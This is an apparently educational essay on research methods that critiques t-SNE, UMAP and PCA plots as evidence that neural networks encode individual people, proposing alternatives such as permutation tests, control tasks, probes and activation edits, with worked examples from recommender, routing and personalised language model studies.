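The right way to split the data into training and test sets depends on the claim. To show that a network recognises a group trait such as a disease, researchers should test it on new people. To show that it recognises particular people, they need to test it on records of the same people from other occasions, so Saeb and colleagues recommend splitting by time for models of a single person. To show that it can tell people apart in general, they need several sessions from each of a set of new people.

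Even a correct split, by person, leaves some confounds. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), a set of responses to Saeb and colleagues, Little argues that it doesn't fix identity confounding. For example, if every patient in a study used one type of phone and every healthy person used another, a classifier could identify patients by their phones and still do well on new people.

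Subtracting the effect of a known confound by regression isn't a safe substitute for better data. *Confound-leakage* shows that the procedure itself can leak information into the data. Removing confounds should normally lower a classifier's score or leave it unchanged, but when the effects of age, sex, education and depression were removed for a classifier that detects attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from speech, its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

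### Activity level as a rival explanation

*Leveraging Scene Context with Dual Networks for Sequential User Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) presents DSPnet, which predicts what people will buy or read from their past behaviour and the parts of the app where it took place. To examine its user representations, the researchers divided users into groups with high, medium and low numbers of past interactions and made a t-SNE plot of 500 users from each group. DSPnet separated the groups clearly, while a rival model mixed them. The researchers count this as an improvement. They also expected the high group to lie farther from the low group than the medium group does.

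This plot is good evidence that DSPnet encodes how active a user has been. The film viewers in an earlier example also separated by activity, and clusters in a plot coloured by person could separate because those people differ in activity.

Activity level may not be a lasting trait. The shopping histories in this study all come from July 2024, so a user in the high group might have bought more than usual because they moved house that month. A researcher could cut a heavy buyer's history to its last five purchases and run the shortened version through the network. If the buyer's point moved in among the light buyers, its original position depended mainly on the length of the history.

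Adding DSPnet's representations to a shopping app's ranking system increased the number of deals by 0.78% in a live test, which is a strong practical result. But information about how active someone is can improve recommendations, so the network could have produced this gain without learning anything more individual.

### Groups of people and individual people

A network can also separate people by a trait that many of them share. Dai, Feng and You (2025), in *PersonalizedRouter*, describe a system that chooses which language model should answer a user's question. They simulated users with a reward that balances quality against cost:

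$$\text{Reward} = \alpha \cdot \text{Performance} - \beta \cdot \text{Cost}$$

The researchers made a t-SNE plot using a single question and ten users. Three users cared mostly about cost ($\alpha$ of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23) and seven mostly about quality ($\alpha$ from 0.94 to 1.00). The plot separated the two groups, and they concluded that the system can infer users' hidden preferences.

The system did infer something, but one yes-or-no fact per user would be enough to produce this plot. The two groups are 0.71 apart in $\alpha$, while neighbours within a group differ by 0.01, so the simulation contains almost no individual differences to find. Ten separate points wouldn't have shown much either, because the system gives each user a unique code, a list of zeros with a single 1, which makes the users distinct before training.

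A small test with real people is more informative. Forty participants each chose their favourite of ten answers to 80 questions. PersonalizedRouter predicted 43.8% of the choices, and the best method without information about who was asking predicted 41.3%. Most of PersonalizedRouter's accuracy therefore came from predicting which answers people in general prefer.

Better-than-chance recognition doesn't show that a layer encodes individual features either. Suppose the 20 streaming customers belong to four taste groups of five, and the layer encodes only the group. A classifier that identifies the group and guesses among its five members will name the correct customer 20% of the time, four times the chance rate. About 19% of a visit's nearest neighbours will belong to the same customer, compared with 5% if the layer encoded nothing. Both results would be highly significant in a shuffling test.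 To detect individual features, the researcher has to test whether the classifier beats 20% among customers in the same group.

The map of human genotypes in de Bodt and colleagues shows how much the visible level of grouping depends on the method. The data cover 26 populations, with about 54,000 genetic variants for each person. UMAP produced large clusters that roughly matched continents, while t-SNE produced smaller ones, including the single families mentioned earlier, which are still groups rather than individuals.

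PCA placed many people from Central and South America between the clusters for their ancestors' continents. This reflects their mixed ancestry better than placing them inside one cluster, as t-SNE can do, although the two PCA axes captured only 5.8% of the variance. A t-SNE plot could similarly place a customer whose tastes combine those of two groups inside one cluster, which would hide what is individual about that customer.

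### Predicting the same person in another condition

A more direct test is to extract a description of someone from one situation and use it to predict what they do in another. Higashi (2025), in *Individuality transfer*, did this with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a person's behaviour in a source condition into a short list of numbers, the "individual latent representation". The decoder turns those numbers into the weights of a small network, which predicts the person's choices in a target condition.

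Higashi trained the system on people who had done both conditions, then tested it on someone who was not in the training data, giving it only that person's behaviour in the source condition. Dezfouli and colleagues had earlier used a similar design between sessions of one task.

The first experiment had 81 participants, after Higashi excluded 42 for reasons such as unusual response times. In each episode, participants made two or three left-or-right choices. Each choice led to one of two states with a probability that changed over time, and the last choice led to a reward or nothing. Higashi used the two-choice version to predict behaviour in the three-choice version, and vice versa. The second experiment used existing data from 60 people who identified noisy pictures of digits. The pictures were easy or difficult, and the instructions stressed either speed or accuracy, so there were four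 conditions and 12 possible transfers from one condition to another.

Higashi's system predicted individual choices better than the comparison models in both experiments. The comparison was a standard learning model in the first experiment and a network in the second, each fitted to the same person's source behaviour. These comparisons favour Higashi's system because only it had learned from other people's behaviour in the target condition. Some of its advantage may come from general patterns in how people behave there.

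A swap test deals with this objection. Higashi built a predictor from one participant's representation and used it to predict another participant's choices. Predictions got worse as the distance between the two participants' representations grew, in both experiments and for every transfer. General information about the target condition can't explain this, since every predictor had it.

When the personalised networks played the choice game themselves, their total rewards correlated with those of the people they imitated (0.67 in one direction and 0.59 in the other). In the digit experiment, they also reproduced some personal weaknesses, such as one participant's trouble with 6 and 7.

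The first version of the paper had plots meant to show that representations from the same participant lie close together. In the published reviews, one reviewer didn't find them fully convincing and asked for numbers, and another couldn't tell what the dots and clusters represented. Higashi agreed and replaced that analysis with the swap test.

The study's conditions are versions of the same task, as the reviewers pointed out, and Higashi expects transfer to fail between tasks that rely on entirely different mental abilities. Participants in the choice game also switched between the two versions in random order, with breaks that could be as short as a minute. If someone was tired or distracted that day, it would have affected their behaviour in both versions, so the representation could have captured that temporary state as well as lasting features of the person. Collecting the source and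 target behaviour weeks apart would separate the two.

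## What a person's path through the plot can show

A t-SNE plot can also show how a network's activations change over time. The researcher saves an activation after every click, runs t-SNE once on all of them, and draws a line through each customer's points in the order of the clicks. The lines don't affect the layout, because t-SNE receives no time stamps or names.

Two patterns can appear in the paths even when the activations contain nothing specific to anyone. If the paths start in a shared area and each then settles in an area of its own, readers tend to conclude that the network is gradually learning what is specific to each customer. If the paths run through different parts of the plot, readers tend to conclude that different people follow different courses.

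### Random drift also produces separate strands

In a recurrent network, each activation usually resembles the previous one, so the nearest neighbours of a customer's activation after click 500 are usually the ones after clicks 499 and 501. t-SNE keeps these neighbours together, and the customer's points form a strand of a single colour, much as overlapping windows from one recording do.

Suppose each of the 20 streaming customers makes 1,000 clicks in one long session, and the network's activation simply drifts at random. Every customer $p$ starts at zero and follows a random walk:

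$$x^{p}_t = x^{p}_{t-1} + \xi^{p}_t$$

The random steps $\xi$ have an average squared length of 1 and come from the same distribution for every customer. The expected squared distance between an activation after click $s$ and one after click $t$ is $|t-s|$ if they belong to the same customer and $t+s$ if they belong to different customers.

After click 500, the expected squared distance between a customer's activation and any of that customer's activations from the previous or next 15 clicks is at most 15. The expected squared distance to any other customer's activation is more than 500. At a perplexity of 30, nearly all of a point's neighbours therefore come from the same customer's clicks just before and after it. Customers share neighbours only near the start, so the plot would probably show 20 coloured strands spreading out from a common centre.

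Real activations can't drift away forever, because most recurrent units have a limited range. A more realistic walk has a weak pull back towards the centre:

$$x^{p}_t = (1-\alpha)\,x^{p}_{t-1} + \xi^{p}_t$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed both kinds of walk. With the pull, the distance from the centre grows, then levels off at about $1/\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$. In many dimensions, the walk keeps wandering at roughly that distance and doesn't return to the centre.

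If $\alpha$ is 0.02, the distance levels off at about five step lengths and reaches 93% of that level within 50 clicks. The steps never get shorter, so the activation hasn't settled anywhere, but the leveling off could easily be mistaken for a sign that the network needs 50 clicks to identify the customer.

The table shows how quickly this walk loses its resemblance to its own past, once it has levelled off.

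| Clicks between two activations of one customer | Squared distance, relative to two different customers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 15 | 26% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

A person's activations 200 clicks apart are hardly more alike than activations from two different people. They form a strand in the plot only because each activation is close to the next.

### Members of a weight-loss website

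*Spoiled for Choice?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports strands of this kind in data from an American weight-loss website. The site offered its members challenges, such as jogging for 30 minutes every day, and the researchers built a system to recommend suitable ones each week. Part of the system is a neural network whose last hidden layer summarizes the member at that time. One branch is recurrent and processes the member's past body weights, challenges, weigh-ins and social activity. The other processes gender, age, starting weight and length of membership. Training moves the summary closer to the challenges the member chose.

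In a t-SNE plot of these summaries, the points formed long strands, so the researchers picked several members at random and plotted their points separately. Each member's points lay close together and tended to form a trajectory, while different members' points were relatively far apart. The researchers concluded that the network effectively captures "the sequential changes in users' behaviors".

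The inputs alone could produce much of this pattern. Gender, age and starting weight are the same every week, so they keep a member's points close together and apart from those of members with different traits. Most of the history is also the same from one week to the next. For example, the week 11 input includes the ten weeks of data that the network already had in week 10. The colours in the plot are consistent with this explanation, since each strand typically contained one gender and older members were mostly at the two sides.

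Zhou and colleagues also plotted two simpler models, and neither showed a clear pattern by user. But one used only past challenge choices and the other only fixed traits, so neither combined traits with a growing history. An untrained copy of their own network would have been a better comparison. They could also have given every member the same gender, age and starting weight to see whether the strands stayed apart.

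A strand may not represent a single person. The data cover 16 weeks, so each member has at most 16 weekly points. At a perplexity of 30, each point's neighbours would have to include other members' points, so similar people could end up in one strand. The researchers thought the points in a strand probably came from "the same or similar users".

Their recommendation results are better evidence that the summaries are useful, though the members' histories evidently help only a little. When they replaced the summaries with plain traits such as gender and age, the estimated rate at which members would choose the recommended challenges fell from 51.2% to 49.8%. Two other measures fell by 1.2 and 1.9 percentage points.

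### Gradual change, speed and turns

t-SNE may hide a gradual change in an activation. The review by de Bodt and colleagues includes a dataset of 20,300 cells from primate brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory. The organoids were up to 120 days old, and their cells form a largely continuous sequence from early to late development. The first axis of the Laplacian eigenmaps plot corresponded to developmental time, and PHATE showed the same progression. UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters instead.

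A customer whose taste changes gradually could likewise appear to jump from one island to another, and a reader might take the islands for distinct stages. De Bodt and colleagues mention two possible remedies: adjusting the strength of the attraction between neighbours, and using a variant of PHATE for systems that change over time.

The length of a path is also a poor guide to how far the activation moved. Suppose a customer's activation moves in steps of 0.1 for 200 clicks and then in steps of 1 for another 200. t-SNE sets the kernel width separately for each point, so the neighbour probabilities are the same in both stretches, except near the join. The two stretches will look about equally long, even though the steps in the second were ten times as large. A path may therefore seem to speed up or slow down when the activation did not.

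Turns in a path are just as hard to interpret. In many dimensions, each step of a random walk is nearly at right angles to the steps before it, so the walk has no lasting direction that a turn could change. A long path must still bend somewhere in the plot to fit around the others. A sudden jump across the plot may only mean that a poor starting layout split the path.

### Paths that merge

Paths that come back together are harder to explain by drift than paths that stay apart, because the random walks above start at the same point and then separate permanently. If two customers' paths later run side by side, their activations may have become similar, though t-SNE can also place dissimilar points next to each other.

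In *Learning to Get Up*, Tao, Gou and colleagues (2022) used merging paths in this way, with body positions instead of activations. They trained controllers to make a simulated human figure stand up after a fall, then ran t-SNE in three dimensions on joint angles, head height and how upright the torso was. The paths of four attempts by one controller began in different places and merged into one. Five controllers that started from the same fallen position took different paths and met again at the standing pose.

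The paths meet at the end, as expected, because every successful attempt ends with the figure upright. The stretch they share before that is more informative, because it suggests that one controller uses the same method from different starting positions. Images of the movements support this. For example, a controller that tends to get the figure up from its front usually rolls it over first if it lands on its back.

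In the researchers' PCA plot of the same data, the merging was less clear and the paths of different controllers were more spread out, so t-SNE may have made the trunk look tighter than it is. Measuring the distances between body positions in different attempts would show whether it did.

They also had to remove the fall and most of the standing phase, because long runs of identical positions can disrupt the neighbour calculation. A customer who leaves the service idle could cause the same problem if the network keeps recording nearly identical activations.

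### Plots from separate runs

If a researcher makes a separate standard t-SNE plot for each month, with one point per customer, a customer's movement between plots doesn't show that the activations changed. Separate runs can arrange the same data differently, so a customer can move from the left of the plot to the right even if the activations stay the same. Rotating one plot to match another corrects only differences in orientation.

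Dynamic t-SNE fits all the months together. If $C_t$ is the ordinary t-SNE cost for month $t$, $n$ is the number of customers and $y_i^t$ is customer $i$'s position in that month, the method minimises

$$\sum_t C_t + \frac{\lambda}{2n} \sum_i \sum_t \lVert y_i^{t+1} - y_i^t \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises movement between consecutive months, and the user sets its weight, $\lambda$. The plots are independent again if $\lambda$ is zero, and the points don't move from month to month if it is very large. Aligned versions of UMAP work similarly.

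This makes positions in different months roughly comparable. It also compares each customer only with other customers in the same month, so a customer's nearest neighbours can no longer be that same customer in earlier months. However, the penalty smooths the paths, so an abrupt change in a customer's activations may look gradual. Each month's plot also still has the usual distortions of t-SNE.

### Curves that PCA creates

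PCA gives every time point the same axes and doesn't tear paths apart, but it creates regular curves out of random drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved this for a single random walk with many steps and far more dimensions than steps. The share of the variance that component $k$ accounts for approaches

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

Every step of the path was random, yet the first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. A researcher who saw these figures would probably conclude, wrongly, that the path follows a simple course.

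After $t$ of $n$ steps, the walk's position on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)/k$. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the first two components trace a smooth U-shaped curve. For a customer with 1,000 clicks, the path would turn at click 500 whatever the customer did. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

A layer of 64 units is too small for the proof to apply to 1,000 clicks. A long conversation with a language model comes closer to meeting the proof's conditions, because it may have a few hundred turns and the model may have thousands of units per layer. A bend well away from the midpoint of a person's path, or one that coincides with a known event in several people's records, would be harder to dismiss.

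This problem also affects data other than random walks. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's finding that PCA produces "phantom oscillations" from signals that merely vary smoothly or are shifted in time. They also cite evidence that jPCA, a related method for finding rotations, can find ones that don't exist. A loop in a customer's path is therefore weak evidence of a recurring habit.

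Some patterns can't come from smoothness. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) considers whether phantom oscillations explain its PCA plots of a network that learned nuclear physics, and argues that the plots contain richer structure. For instance, they separate even from odd numbers of protons. Smoothness makes consecutive numbers similar, so it can't explain that split. A comparable pattern in the streaming data would be an activation that jumps to the same region every weekend and back on Monday.

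### Paths over interactions and snapshots over training

A path over a customer's clicks shows how the network's activation changes as the network takes in more of the record. It doesn't show the network learning in the usual sense, because the weights stay fixed along the path unless the service keeps training the network during use. To see what training does, a researcher has to save copies of the network at several stages of training and give each copy the same records.

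Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026) plotted snapshots of this kind in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small recurrent networks on a simulated ring of ten positions. An agent moves one position at a time in either direction and receives a signal at only one position, so the network has to track how far the agent has moved. They compared an additive network, which treats the agent's last action as another input, with a multiplicative network, which uses different weights for each action.

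The t-SNE plots of the networks' activations were coloured by position and by last action. A successful network should produce ten clusters, one for each position. After 100,000 training steps, the multiplicative network's activations were still quite separated by action. By 300,000 steps, they mostly clustered by position, whatever the last action had been. The additive network's activations were still strongly separated by action after 500,000 steps.

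These plots are more convincing than most because the researchers knew the true positions and measured prediction error, which was lower for the multiplicative network. They also compared typical training runs, in which the additive network failed to separate the positions at all. But they chose different training stages for the two networks to show the main milestones, so the snapshots alone are a poor way to compare how fast the networks learned.

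The ring also shows that recurrent networks don't always produce strands. The agent changes position with every move, so the activation of a successful network jumps from cluster to cluster. Each activation's nearest neighbours come mostly from other visits to the same position, not from the moments just before and after. A researcher can check which case applies by counting how many of an activation's nearest neighbours are only a few steps away in time.

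Paths of a network's weights need the same caution as paths of its activations. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of two image classifiers during training and found that the variance was distributed across the principal components much as it is for a random walk with a steady drift.

### Comparisons that account for drift

A researcher can test for drift by changing the records or replacing the activations with artificial ones, then repeating the plot with the same settings.

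| Comparison | What it preserves | What it removes | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each customer's clicks and rerun the network | The customer's clicks | Their order | Whether the course of the path depends on order |
| Deal whole visits at random to 20 invented customers and rerun the network | Realistic visits | Any link between a customer's visits | Whether separate strands require real people |
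| Generate random walks with the same smoothness | The typical rate of change | All differences between people | Whether drift alone produces the strands |
| Randomise the timing of the waves in each path | Each person's average and smoothness | The particular course | Whether loops and turns are unusual |

In the first comparison, the researcher has to shuffle the clicks before they enter the network, because shuffling the time labels on a finished plot only redraws the lines. The strands will probably remain even after the clicks are shuffled, because each activation still depends on the previous one. If the shuffled paths end close to the real ones, the final position depends mainly on what the customer clicked, not on the order.

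The researcher can estimate $\alpha$ for the random walks from how quickly the real activations stop resembling earlier ones, and use the same value for everyone. If the artificial strands look as separate as the real ones, the real strands are not evidence of features of individual people.

The last comparison treats each unit's activation over time as a sum of waves. The researcher keeps each wave's size but shifts its timing at random, using the same shifts for all units. Since this leaves each person's average in place, it can't test whether people differ. It also works only for paths without a strong overall trend, so the researcher should leave out the first clicks, when every customer is moving away from the same starting point.

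Distances in all 64 dimensions give a more direct answer. The researcher can measure what share of an activation's nearest neighbours belong to the same customer, ignoring any within 200 clicks of it. For the walk with $\alpha = 0.02$, the share should be close to the chance level of 3% to 4%. A much higher share would mean that widely separated parts of a customer's record resemble each other. But a random walk with no pull towards the centre would also give a high share, because its later positions build on its earlier ones.

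Separate visits avoid that problem, provided the network's memory is reset before each one. The researcher can measure the distance between the activations from two visits by the same customer after one click, two clicks and so on, then do the same for visits by two different customers. If the activations only drift randomly, the two distances remain equal on average. If they increasingly reflect who the customer is, the same-customer distance should shrink relative to the different-customer distance as the clicks accumulate.

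## Tests that do not depend on the plot

A researcher who has the activations and the customers' names can test whether the two are related without t-SNE, by using all 64 dimensions to measure how well the activations distinguish people. To find out whether the network uses that information, the researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Three measurements in the full space

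Nearest-neighbour identification is the simplest measurement. For each of the 600 visits, the researcher finds the other visit with the closest activation and guesses that the same customer made both. The score is the share of correct guesses, which would be about 5% by chance.

The silhouette score also measures how wide the gaps between customers are. Its chance level is slightly below zero because the formula uses the smallest of the 19 average distances to other customers, so the right baseline is the score computed with shuffled customer names.

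A probe can find information that distances hide. For an activation $h$, a linear probe computes a probability for each of the 20 customers:

$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

With 64 units, $W$ and $b$ contain 1,300 adjustable numbers. The researcher could train the probe on each customer's first 20 visits (400 in total) and test it on the last ten (200 in total). A probe of this size can memorise much of its training data, so only its accuracy on the unseen visits counts. Chance accuracy is again 5%.

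The three scores can disagree. Suppose three of the 64 units have a nearly constant value for each customer, while the other 61 vary with the films on offer, and customers differ on the three units about as much as visits differ on the others. By a rough calculation, nearest-neighbour identification would be right only about 10% of the time and the silhouette score would be close to zero, but a probe with enough training data could identify the customer almost every time.

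These invented results show how to read the scores together:

| Nearest neighbour | Silhouette | Probe | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.50 | 98% | Identity dominates the activations |
| 95% | 0.01 | 98% | A customer's visits are closest to each other, but only slightly |
| 10% | 0.00 | 95% | A few units or directions identify the customer |
| 5% | -0.01 | 5% | These tests find no information about identity |

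### A permutation test, step by step

Suppose the researcher saved five activations during each visit, or 3,000 in all. A permutation test of nearest-neighbour identification would work as follows:

1. Choose the layer, the measure and the number of shuffles before looking at any results.
2. Calculate the real score, ignoring neighbours from the same visit.
3. Keep each visit's five activations together and shuffle the names among the 600 visits, so that every customer still has 30.
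4. Calculate the score again with the shuffled names.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 999 shuffled scores.
6. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. If there are $k$ of them, the p-value is $(k+1)/1000$.

For a probe, the researcher has to repeat the training after every shuffle.

Shuffling whole visits matters because activations from one visit resemble each other and tend to have neighbours in the same places. If all five activations from a visit always succeed or fail together, the 3,000 activations provide only as much evidence as 600 independent ones, and shuffled scores would typically vary by about 1 percentage point around chance. If the researcher shuffled single activations instead, the scores would vary by only about 0.4 points, and a real score of 6.5% would look almost impossible by chance when it is fairly ordinary. If customers often make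 several visits in one evening, the researcher should shuffle whole evenings for the same reason.

A score of 8% or 9% could easily have a p-value of 0.001. That would be good evidence of some connection between activations and names, but the guesses would still be wrong more than 90% of the time. The average may also hide large differences between people. If the method recognised one customer 80% of the time and the other 19 at the chance rate, the overall score would be about 9%. Reporting the score for each customer would show these differences.

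A small effect can also come from a confound. Suppose ten customers watch on phones and ten on televisions, and the layer encodes only the device. A visit's nearest neighbour would belong to the same customer 9.7% of the time, twice the chance rate. To test for anything beyond the device, the researcher can shuffle names only among visits on the same device. The shuffled scores would also centre on 9.7%, so the apparent effect would disappear. If every customer had a different device, this test would be impossible because no two customers' names could be swapped.

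*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of restricted shuffle for language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better with the real labels.

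### Control tasks and their critics

A flexible probe's accuracy may come more from its own ability to learn than from information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

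| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

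A control task for the streaming data needs labels that recur in the unseen visits. For example, the researcher could randomly assign one of the 20 names to each film and label each visit with the name given to its first film. A high score would show that the probe can learn arbitrary labels from the content of a visit.

Critics disagree about what a control score means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

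*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task must come from the probe. Its method scored 74.5% on such a task, although other tests suggested that the method could learn little by itself. Activations that encode each word's identity make the control task easier for any probe. Similarly, a control score on the streaming data might be high because the layer encodes the opening film, rather than because the probe is too powerful.

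A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Even if that is right, high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property.

### Information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that information can be readable from a network's activations without being used by the network, and can also be used without being readable. They trained a 12-layer vision network to count black shapes in an image. The network has an activation for each patch of the image and a summary activation that it uses for the answer.

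Huang and Chang tested whether the network uses the information in an activation by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. For example, they ran the network on an image with two shapes and on the same image with one shape removed, then copied the remaining shape's activation from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though the count could be predicted only poorly from such activations with probes. In the last layers, the count could be predicted from shape patches with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the answer. They tentatively suggest that by then the summary activation no longer takes information from the patches.

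A probe could recognise the customers almost perfectly from a layer that has no effect on the next-click prediction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar case in networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read many properties of the puzzle from the activations, but removing the directions the probes found harmed performance about as much as removing random ones.

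*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguishes between information that a probe can read in a language model's activations and information that affects the model's output. The researchers broke the activations into many features, then made two rankings of them, one by how much they mattered to a probe and one by how much they affected the output. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

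A failed edit along one probe's direction is weak evidence that the network ignores the variable, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. In experiments that included a small transformer, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary regression probes read a variable well but gave directions that failed when the researchers used them to edit the activations. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, found directions that mostly worked, provided the researchers chose the size of the penalty by testing such edits.

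### Removing, swapping and scaling the person's component

To test whether the streaming network uses what it encodes about customers, the researcher first needs an estimate of each customer's component. One simple estimate, $a_p$, is the average activation over customer $p$'s training visits minus the average over everyone's. The researcher can then edit the activation $h$ of a new visit and let the network continue from there:

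$$h_{\text{scaled}} = h + (\alpha - 1)\,a_p, \qquad h_{\text{swapped}} = h - a_p + a_q$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the component, and setting it to 1 leaves the activation unchanged. In the swap, customer $q$'s component replaces $p$'s. Each edit leads to a different prediction if the network uses the component:

| Edit | Prediction | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The output fits customer $p$ worse and resembles the output for an average customer | Remove a random vector of the same length |
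| Swap | The output fits $p$'s clicks worse and $q$'s clicks better | Swap in a component estimated from $p$'s other visits |
| Scale from 0 to 1 | The output fits $p$ increasingly well | Scale a random vector |
| Scale beyond 1 | $p$'s habits appear exaggerated, until the output breaks down | Check outputs that shouldn't depend on the person |

The swap is the most informative edit because almost any change can make predictions worse, but a random change is unlikely to make them fit a specific other customer better.

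### Scaling and swapping in a personalised language model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, tried both scaling and swapping. Their system, LatentPersonal, adapts a frozen language model to a user through a vector of 16 numbers, $z_u$. An encoder calculates the vector from a few of the user's past interactions. The vector then changes the weights of the model's layers by

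$$\Delta W_u = B\,\operatorname{diag}(z_u)\,A$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are the same for everyone. They define 16 adjustments to each layer, and the user's vector sets the strength of each one. Training rewards vectors that help the model reproduce the user's other replies and penalises vectors that carry more information than necessary. None of the test users appeared in training.

The paper includes UMAP plots of the user vectors for four datasets, coloured by whether the encoder had seen one, two, four or eight interactions. The four colours mostly shared the same regions and shifted gradually as the number of interactions grew. This supports the researchers' conclusion that more data refines a user's position without moving it to a separate space. They later say the same plots suggest that different users occupy distinct regions, but the plots can't show this because the colours don't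 identify individual users.

The scaling experiment used HiCUPID, a set of conversations for testing personalised assistants. The researchers multiplied each user's vector by a factor from 0 to 2 and scored the model's replies. The scores included ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with a reference reply, and a content rating, for which another language model judged from 1 to 10 how well the reply's content suited the user.

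| Factor | ROUGE-1, one interaction | Content rating, one interaction | Content rating, eight interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.161 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.349 | 5.12 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.394 | 5.75 | 6.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.383 | 5.72 | 6.13 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 5.95 | 6.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.381 | 5.63 | 5.93 |
| 2 | 0.388 | 5.63 | 5.97 |

The model clearly uses the vector. As the vector's strength increases, the scores rise steeply, peak at the original strength of 1 and then fall slightly. However, the peak is weak evidence about individuals, because the model was trained with vectors at that strength.

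The scores drop at 0 because a vector of zeros makes $\Delta W_u$ zero, which switches off all the adaptation, including whatever the system learned about HiCUPID replies in general. The scores at 0 are exactly those of the original language model, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement is personal.

A second experiment can test whether the system has learned features of individual people. The researchers kept the trained system and the test questions the same but replaced each user's vector with the vectors of five other users in turn, or with the average vector of the training users.

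| Vector | ROUGE-1, one interaction | Content rating, one interaction | Content rating, eight interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.416 | 5.95 | 6.24 |
| Average of training users | 0.379 | 5.64 | 5.63 |
| Another user's | 0.337 | 5.48 | 5.42 |
| All zeros | 0.161 | 3.57 | 3.57 |

The average vector contains nothing about the particular user, yet with one interaction it produces about 85% of the improvement in ROUGE-1 and 87% of the improvement in the content rating. With eight interactions, its share of the improvement in the content rating falls to 77%, so the personal share of that improvement grows as the system receives more interactions from the user.

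The model did worse with another user's vector than with the average one, as we would expect if the vectors encode differences between users and the model uses them. This is much better evidence than the UMAP plots. The advantage of a user's own vector over the average is less certain when the system has seen only one interaction. The difference in ROUGE-1 is 0.037, while the margin of error on the own-vector score alone is 0.041. Comparing the two scores for each user might give a more precise estimate.

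A better scaling experiment would start from the average vector $\bar{z}$ and scale only the user's departure from it:

$$z' = \bar{z} + \alpha\,(z_u - \bar{z})$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the model would keep everything it had learned about users in general and lose only what was specific to this user. The researchers could also swap vectors between users with similar interests, since random swaps can't distinguish individual features from the preferences of a group.

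### Agents whose embeddings showed no visible structure

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a network using information about individuals or groups that its designers couldn't see. The network, ToMnet, observes artificial agents moving through small mazes and predicts what they will do next. One part summarises an agent's past episodes as a "character embedding", a short list of numbers. Another summarises what the agent has done so far in the current maze. A third uses both summaries to make the predictions.

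In one experiment, the researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 new ones. Of the three types of agent, one couldn't see the maze, one could see nearby squares but had no memory, and one had both sight and memory. Each agent also preferred one of four objects. A two-number embedding gave poor results in training, so the researchers used eight numbers. They then found it difficult to see any structure in the embeddings.

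The embeddings nevertheless mattered to ToMnet's predictions. To test this, the researchers shuffled the embeddings among agents, so that ToMnet predicted one agent's behaviour from another agent's embedding. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability that ToMnet gave to the agent's actual next move. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability.

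| Information available to ToMnet | Loss on new agents | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct character and current episode | 0.73 | 48% |
| Neither summary | 1.12 | 33% |
| Another agent's character, correct current episode | 1.69 | 18% |

A wrong character was worse than no summary at all. Anyone who had judged ToMnet by how its embeddings looked would have missed this.

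The researchers then added an information bottleneck. They replaced each embedding with a bell-shaped distribution and penalized departures from a standard one, which favors keeping only information that helps the network's predictions. The new embeddings used only four of the eight dimensions. Two of these separated the three types of agent, and the other two separated agents by preferred object. For agents that couldn't see, the embeddings did not encode the preferred object.

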